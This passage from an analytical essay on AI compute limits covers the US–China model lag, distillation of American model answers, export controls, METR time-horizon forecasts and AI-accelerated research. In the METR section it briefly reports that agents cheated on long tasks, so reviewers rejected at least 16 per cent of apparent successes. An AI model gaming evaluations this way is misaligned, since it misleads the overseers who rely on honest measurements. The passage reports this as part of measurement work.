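Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the advantage in computing power, a tenfold disadvantage means a lag of less than a year. The growth rates used here are rough, and slower growth would make every lag longer.

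The United States has about four to five times as much computing power as China uses, which implies a lag of about seven to eight months, somewhat longer than the measured lag. The gap between individual companies is wider. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so by the same calculation either company should be more than 11 months behind. If their best models are really four to six months behind, something else has helped them as much as having about three to four times the computing power would have.

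### Training on American answers

Distillation could account for much of that difference. A developer sends questions to a strong model, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train an Alibaba model further. They also warned that heavy reliance on distillation could make developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

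A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method lets a developer reuse the result of one expensive query many times. The American company has already paid for the training and experiments behind a good answer, so the Chinese developer avoids part of that cost but still needs chips to train and run its own model.

Companies use distillation on a much larger scale. In September 2026 Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it suspected were for distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. That is almost 20,000 times the number of examples in the Shanghai project, although the total covers several companies and many of the exchanges may have been of little use.

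The sources disagree about how much distillation helps, and all have reasons to favour their own account. A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation and credits its own changes to the model's architecture, according to 蕃新聞's *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (2026).

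The most useful estimate comes from DeepSeek's researchers, who thought that losing access to distillation completely could increase their lag from between three and six months to nine months. Distillation would then shorten the lag by three to six months, which by the formula above is equivalent to having about two to three and a half times as much computing power. The News International does not explain where it got this estimate, so it is weak evidence, but an effect of this size could explain why start-ups do better than expected from their computing power.

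If chips become scarcer while distillation continues, Chinese developers should fall behind only slowly. They should fall behind faster if American companies block distillation too, as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to do. But blocking it everywhere is hard. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has already switched to other American companies' models.

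### Published methods and the advantage of following

Research papers also spread methods without using any chips. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, points out that Chinese labs usually publish detailed papers with each major release, and that researchers in China write more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. He puts the gap at only two to three months and doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress. Open publication helps explain why so many Chinese companies are close to one another, and in November 2025 CAISI noted that a growing number of them were reaching the domestic frontier. Publication explains less about the gap with the United States, because the leading American labs publish few of their best methods.

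Even if a lab publishes no paper, its new product shows other developers what is possible. Suppose a leading lab tests ten ideas, each using the same amount of compute, and one works. A follower that can tell from the finished model which idea worked needs to run only one test. In practice it learns only part of the answer, but it still avoids many failures. scaling01 found that Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. That fits the idea that following is easier, but it also fits other explanations, such as training aimed at well-known benchmarks.

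A lab that saves effort by copying should get close to the leader without passing it, which fits Epoch AI's finding that every frontier model since 2023 has been American. If China had fewer chips, following would still take less effort than leading, but Chinese labs would need longer to test each copied idea and turn it into a product. They would also learn less if American labs kept their best models private for longer.

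### Foreign chips and divided resources

Chip shortages constrained some Chinese models less than it seems. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If so, Kimi K3 is poor evidence that a Chinese lab could do without American chips. Older models relied on Western hardware too. Epoch AI counted 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024 that had some Chinese involvement, and over 90 per cent of them were trained on it.

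This explanation makes the clearest prediction about the effect of tighter rules. If China lost all its rented computing power, about 36 per cent of its total, the formula implies that its lag would grow by about two months. A company that lost half its computing power would fall another three months behind. The delay would be longer if the company also had to rewrite its software for Huawei's chips.

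China could offset some of its shortage of computing power by concentrating its chips in a few labs, but so far it has spread them across many. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that the Chinese AI chips then in production could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year, about 200 times as many as the largest training runs of 2024 needed. It still thought they were probably not enough to create leading models, because dozens of developers shared them, many of the chips were running models for users, and large Huawei clusters were inefficient.

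Concentration of computing power therefore can't explain the small gap at the national level, though a start-up can put most of its own chips into one training run. China could still try pooling its computing power. If the largest lab had a fifth of the country's total, giving it the rest would increase its supply fivefold and, by the formula, shorten its lag by almost eight months. In practice the gain would be smaller, because the chips are of different types and in different places, and many are already needed to serve users.

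### Efficiency under scarcity

Bloomberg Intelligence describes American labs as relying on plentiful Nvidia chips and Chinese labs as taking a leaner approach. The latest Chinese example is GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on 23 November 2026. It builds on a model with 750 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai can get similar results from a model a third to a quarter of the size.

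Kimi K3 is a worse example of efficiency. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, probably more than some of the American models it beats, and scaling01 finds that it uses more tokens to reach an answer. It is priced 40 per cent below Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but that may reflect a thin profit margin rather than low costs.

American labs are also becoming more efficient, and they have more chips for the experiments that lead to these gains. Efficiency narrows the gap only if Chinese labs improve faster or adopt American improvements quickly. Scarcity gives Chinese labs a stronger reason to save computing power, so tighter export controls should produce more models like GLM-5.4. Those savings would make up for some of the lost chips, but once American labs learned the same techniques, they could apply them to far more chips.

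### Where the shortage shows first

A developer can match a benchmark score with one good training run and enough chips to run the benchmark. Serving millions of users and running many experiments take far more chips, so a shortage should affect those activities before it affects benchmark scores.

The number of people who use Chinese models doesn't show how many chips China has for serving them, because most of their developers publish the weights, and American and European companies can run the models on their own Nvidia chips. Graylin reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, were Chinese in April 2026. The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy. Besides its commercial advantages, publishing weights lets a company with few chips reach many more users than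 it could serve itself.

The low price of Kimi K3 is some evidence against a severe shortage of computing power to serve users, since a company that couldn't meet demand would normally charge more. Alibaba and Tencent also say Chinese chips are good enough to run finished models. Larger models, like those now coming from American labs, may be harder to serve. A commenter on *On Kimi K3* argues that a model as large as Mythos probably needs bigger groups of tightly connected chips or a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese companies can't easily get.

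Release dates are clearer signs of a shortage. Z.ai's flagship GLM-5.5, designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, is late, and the company released the much smaller GLM-5.4 in its place. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next, Kimi K4, would normally arrive around January 2027. 蕃新聞 reports an insider's estimate that it may slip to mid-2027 because computing power inside China can't make up the shortfall.

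Moonshot has also cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Business Times puts the late-November price of a B300 at $7.19 an hour, so $150 million would rent about 2,400 chips for a year, or 6,000 H100e. That is about half a per cent of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025, yet Moonshot's next model may be six months late without deals of this kind. The company has since rented more capacity in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips, which suggests that it doesn't have enough computing power.

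The formula predicts a delay of about three months for a company that loses half its computing power, but Moonshot's insider expects about six. The difficulty of switching to other chips or the distillation crackdown may explain the difference, and the insider may also be exaggerating. The chip rule and the stronger defences against distillation came at nearly the same time, so we can't tell from the delays how much each contributed. Moonshot's use of Google and Meta models may help to separate the two effects. If Moonshot can still distil freely and Kimi K4 is late anyway, chips are the more likely cause.

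### Does the small gap show that chips don't limit China?

The small gap refutes the claim that export controls stop China from training models close to the frontier, but it doesn't show that chips are no longer China's binding constraint. Chinese developers still pay double for smuggled chips, rent chips on other continents and delay models when they lose access to them. They stay close to the frontier because a large disadvantage in computing power sets them back only months, and because American models and foreign data centres make up for part of the shortfall.

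These substitutes depend on decisions made in the United States, so the lag could grow quickly. If distillation stopped completely, DeepSeek's estimate implies a lag of about nine months. Losing all rented chips would add about two more. With only domestic production and smuggling, China's computing power would grow about 1.5-fold in 2026, compared with 2.6-fold worldwide, and each year of such a difference would add two to three months to the lag. Enforcement will probably be incomplete, and Chinese labs could pool their chips or find better methods. For late 2027, forecasters should therefore consider lags from about five months, if the present substitutes survive, to about 14 months, if nearly all of them fail.

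## How far do timelines move under each assumption?

Slower growth in chips, power or money delays AI progress, but the length of the delay depends on how strongly capability responds to computing power. Forecasters often estimate dates using an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced this measure in March 2025.

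METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. An AI agent tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which the agent has a 50 per cent chance of success on that curve. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person. The tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most office work, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do any job that takes a day.

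### How the time horizon depends on computing power

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, derives the rule that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in computing power. "Growth" here means the yearly change in the natural logarithm, so a quantity that quadruples in a year has a growth of ln 4, or 1.39. In the derivation, Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used for training, E is the computing power used for experiments, and A is the quality of algorithms, measured as the factor by which better methods multiply the effect of training.

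The derivation begins with the assumption that the time horizon depends only on effective training compute, A × C. If a 1 per cent increase in effective compute always raises the time horizon by the same percentage, γ, then

*growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)*

Better algorithms come from experiments, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

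*yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio stays constant only if its top and bottom grow at the same rate, which gives

*growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E*

If algorithms improved faster than this for a while, ideas would become harder to find faster than new experiments could compensate, and progress would slow down again. Finally, suppose that a lab always divides its research computing power between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then grow at the same rate, and

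*growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power*

Everything before the last term is constant, so if computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker put γ at about 0.454 and take an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With those values, the time horizon doubles every 6.8 months if computing power grows fourfold a year. METR measured a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, so the formula fits that period well.

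The model leaves out researchers, assuming that computing power for experiments is the bottleneck and that extra research labour, human or AI, adds nothing. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

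The three researchers used two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether γ is constant. Models within a family share nearly the same algorithms and differ mainly in training compute. The researchers estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores and measured some of the Llama ones directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. A single slope fitted to all 30 data points explained 91 per cent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, over a roughly ten-thousandfold range of compute.

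The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same data, which wastes some of the computing power spent on the largest. Correcting for this raised the figure to 95 per cent. The test supports the theory, but it covers only two model families, both far behind the current frontier. If returns to computing power do diminish, delays would be longer than the simple formula implies.

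Whitfill, Snodin and Becker based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending plans, under which its computing power would grow at about the usual rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would then complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because models have more progress left to make when growth slows. In a version of the forecast with diminishing returns, even one-week tasks are delayed by seven years instead of two.

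### METR's current trend

The time horizon has grown faster in recent years than the seven-month figure suggests. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days for the original set. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's published data, gives 129 days as of October 2026, with a 95 per cent interval of 104 to 158. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements again in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

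The current time horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the older tasks, because too few of them are long enough to challenge the newest models. Cheating also inflates results on the longest tasks. Metavert reports that METR's reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

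The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, an error of that size moves every forecast date by about five months.

Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could make past progress a poor guide to the future, but there is no sign of a slowdown above 30 minutes so far. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in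 August 2025, and Opus 4.6's was more than five times as long six months later.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious objection by comparing extrapolated time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does on their employees' real work. For early September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability, while the company data imply 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, making the extrapolation 133 and 177 times too high by those measures. When Naam compares the same models instead of the best available ones, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. Part of the difference may come from requests that nobody could have completed, which Naam also discusses.

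Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, so the two metrics measure different things. If the ratio of 33 stayed constant, AI would reach each milestone in real work about 22 months after reaching it on METR's tasks. Naam finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. The dates below therefore apply to well-specified technical tasks, not to jobs.

### Dates for each limit

If the proportional rule holds, a slowdown multiplies the time needed for each further doubling by

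*delay factor = ln(past growth of computing power) / ln(new growth of computing power)*

The table is an illustrative calculation, not a published forecast. A factor of 2 means that every doubling takes twice as long. The calculation assumes a past growth rate of fourfold a year, roughly what OpenAI achieved in the two years to the end of 2025. The time horizon starts at 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every 130 days, reaching about 68 hours by January 2027, when each limit takes effect. The table counts a month of work as 167 hours and a year as 2,000 hours, and both horizons are measured at 50 per cent reliability.

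| Assumed limit from January 2027 | Growth of computing power per year | Delay factor | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4-fold | 1 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| World chip stock, 2025 rate | 3-fold | 1.26 | August 2027 | March 2029 |
| World chip stock, latest rate | 2.6-fold | 1.45 | September 2027 | July 2029 |
| World chips, from packaging plans | 1.9-fold | 2.2 | December 2027 | October 2030 |
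| US power, growth of the largest site | 2.3 × 1.4 = 3.2-fold | 1.19 | July 2027 | January 2029 |
| US power, slow national growth | 1.25 × 1.4 = 1.75-fold | 2.5 | February 2028 | April 2031 |
| Spending, older price trend | 1.7 × 1.3 = 2.2-fold | 1.75 | October 2027 | January 2030 |
| Spending, newer price trend | 1.7 × 1.49 = 2.5-fold | 1.49 | September 2027 | August 2029 |

The power rows multiply growth in electricity by a 40 per cent yearly gain in efficiency, and the spending rows multiply growth in spending by the gain in computing power per dollar.

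AI reaches one-month tasks between June 2027 and February 2028, whichever limit applies. That eight-month range is smaller than the uncertainty about the current time horizon. For one-year tasks, the range is more than two and a half years. The large delay that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found for one-month tasks has mostly disappeared, because on the newer trend AI reaches those tasks before the slowdown that OpenAI's plans implied for 2028.

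A developer can make its largest site four times as big without using any more electricity, by putting all its chips on one campus instead of spreading them over four, so the row for the largest American site does not describe the country's power supply. The national figure of 1.25-fold is closer to the growth that would follow if AI received half of the effective generating capacity that developers planned to add in 2026, and the same amount every year until 2030. American AI's power supply would then grow by about 27 per cent a year from roughly 34 GW at the end of 2026. If AI received all of that capacity, its power supply would grow by 43 per cent a year and the delay factor would fall to about 2. Companies would also have to replace old chips regularly to get the full 40 per cent gain in efficiency.

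A halt in spending growth would cause a longer delay than any in the table. If spending rose 70 per cent in 2027 and then stayed flat, close to what analysts expect, computing power would then grow by only 30 to 49 per cent a year. AI would reach one-year tasks between September 2031 and February 2034.

China needs a separate calculation because its models start about five months behind. If it began with 2.8 million H100e and added only Huawei's 880,000 a year, its computing power would grow 1.3-fold and the delay factor would be about 5. One-year tasks would then arrive in December 2037. Including other Chinese chips and smuggled ones would raise growth to about 1.5-fold, lower the factor to 3.4 and bring the date forward to May 2034.

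The formula is least reliable for slowdowns as severe as these. If computing power stopped growing, the formula would give an infinite delay factor, even though researchers could still find better methods with the chips they had. The formula describes the pace that algorithmic progress eventually settles at, and progress takes longer to reach that pace when computing power grows slowly. The formula therefore exaggerates the delay in China for the first few years.

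### The first country and its lead

The three kinds of forecast combine these limits differently. A single-constraint forecast applies growth in the world's chip stock to everyone. A country-by-country forecast might treat the United States as limited by power and China as limited by chip supply. In the example of a linked forecast below, the leading American labs keep growing fourfold through 2027 by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and then grow at the world's rate of 2.6-fold. China keeps some access to foreign chips and methods.

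| Forecast | United States, one-year tasks | China, one-year tasks | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-constraint | July 2029 | February 2030 | 7 months |
| Country-by-country | April 2031 | May 2034 | 3 years |
| Linked | January 2029 | June 2029 to June 2030 | 5 to 17 months |

The lead over China lengthens from five months to seven in the single-constraint forecast, even though both countries' computing power grows at the same rate. China is still the same number of doublings behind, but each doubling takes 1.45 times as long. A worldwide chip shortage would therefore give the leading country more time before others caught up, even without export controls.

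The country-by-country forecast gives the latest dates and by far the longest American lead. Its first arrival date is too late because it leaves out American companies' option to build abroad. It also overstates the lead by assuming that Chinese labs learn nothing from American ones.

The linked range for China comes from an estimated lag of 5 to 14 months in late 2027, plus up to three months for another year of slow chip growth. The American date is earlier than in the single-constraint forecast because one lab can grow faster than the world as a whole for a while. The American date would slip by a few months if power shortages delayed American sites. For comparison, the AI Futures Model's projected slowdown in inputs moved its forecast of a superhuman coder by about a year.

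The forecasts differ by 27 months on when AI will first do one-year tasks, but by only eight months on one-month tasks. The choice of forecast matters more for the lead, which is up to seven times as long in one forecast as in another. A rough treatment of national limits is therefore much more acceptable when estimating when AI will first do a year's work than when estimating how long export controls would preserve an advantage.

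### If algorithms improve without more chips

All these dates assume that algorithmic progress slows when growth in computing power slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly twofold to 37-fold. METR's newer trend suggests a higher figure. Its doubling time of 130 days means that the time horizon grows sevenfold a year. If γ is still 0.454 and training compute has grown fourfold a year, algorithms must have improved about 18-fold a year to account for the rest.

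That number includes everything that raises the time horizon except more training compute, such as better training on long tasks and better software around the model. It also depends on an estimate of γ from two older model families. If newer models gain more from each unit of training compute, less of the improvement comes from algorithms.

This progress might not continue if computing power grew more slowly, so the next table compares the proportional rule with two cases in which algorithms keep improving at a fixed pace.

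| Growth of computing power | Delay factor if algorithms slow too | If algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | If algorithms improve 18-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 1.45 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| 1.9-fold | 2.2 | 1.39 | 1.21 |
| 1.75-fold | 2.5 | 1.45 | 1.24 |
| 1.5-fold | 3.4 | 1.59 | 1.30 |

With slow growth in American power (1.75-fold), AI reaches one-year tasks in April 2031 under the proportional rule, in July 2029 if algorithms steadily improve 3.5-fold a year, and in February 2029 if they improve 18-fold a year. Changing the assumption about algorithms therefore moves the date by more than two years, almost as much as changing which limit from the earlier table applies.

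Algorithmic progress probably depends partly on new chips. Researchers need experiments to find out which ideas work, so progress would probably slow somewhat if they had fewer chips than planned. But some improvements, such as better training data or better tools for agents, need little computing power to develop. A shortage of chips or power would cause large delays only if it were severe and algorithmic progress depended heavily on new chips.

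For China, the source of better algorithms matters even more. Chinese labs learn from research papers, American products and the answers of American models, but the delay factor of 3.4 assumes that they discover everything through their own experiments. If the methods they learn from others improve 3.5-fold a year and keep reaching them as quickly as they do now, the factor falls to 1.59, and China reaches one-year tasks in June 2030 instead of May 2034. That date matches the late end of the linked range. Most of the three-year lead in the country-by-country forecast therefore comes from assuming that ideas don't spread between countries.

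### Can research labour replace computing power?

AI systems that do research could weaken the link between chips and progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker tested a version of their model that includes human researchers and gives labour about twice the weight of computing power in producing better algorithms (0.67 against 0.33). In that version, halving the growth of computing power would still slow the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the original model. Adding researchers makes little difference because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, and because computing power also contributes directly through training.

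AI labour can grow much faster than that. With the same weights, total research labour would have to grow 3.9-fold a year to cancel a slowdown in the growth of computing power from fourfold to 2.6-fold, and 8.8-fold a year to cancel a slowdown to 1.75-fold. It would have to sustain that pace because ideas keep getting harder to find.

These figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, but the true value could be quite different. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When they counted all research computing power equally, they got an elasticity well above 1, so labour could replace computing power easily. They got an elasticity close to zero when they instead assumed that experiments have to be almost as large as the best current models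 to be useful, which means that a lab needs ever more computing power to keep running the same number of experiments.

The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about automated research. With equal weights, tenfold labour and no extra computing power would raise research output 4.3-fold at an elasticity of 2, but by only 8 per cent at an elasticity of 0.1. The data cannot show which version is right, because labs added researchers and chips at the same time. The answer probably depends more on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models than on any of the statistics.

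More recently, METR (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration*. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well the data support the conclusion.

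In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much faster researchers would have to work to produce this result. Cotra reasons that capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, so if algorithms alone account for the doubling, they must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power. If both matter equally and only labour has sped up, the speed-up in labour must be roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra puts the labour speed-up at four to nine times.

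Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times, because several months of faster progress have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times. But people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and the calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power. At a much lower elasticity, no amount of extra labour could have doubled the pace without more computing power. So if METR is right about what caused the doubling, labour and computing power can replace each other at least moderately well.

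If time horizons accelerated as much as Anthropic's capabilities did, they would double every 65 days. Counting from Opus 4.6, AI would have reached one-month tasks in October 2026 and would reach one-year tasks in June 2027, 15 months earlier than on the trend without a slowdown. This 15-month gain is larger than the nine-month delay from growth in the world's chip stock. The older METR tasks are too short to confirm or rule out such rapid growth.

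Anthropic's experience does not show what would happen during a chip shortage, because its spending on computing power was growing about fourfold a year. A lab with abundant AI labour but little computing power, possibly a Chinese one, could have many more ideas than it can test.

Experiments with individual tasks suggest large gains on some kinds of research work. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Anthropic's newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from using a better model, so it doesn't measure the total benefit of AI. The study also covers only one task, and anyone can check success on it by timing the script.

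AI does worse when answers are harder to check. In its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, but its researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. After an evaluation in September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, could fully automate AI research. People therefore still choose most research directions. Until models can pick the most promising experiments, automation will speed up the coding around experiments more than it reduces the number of chips the experiments need.
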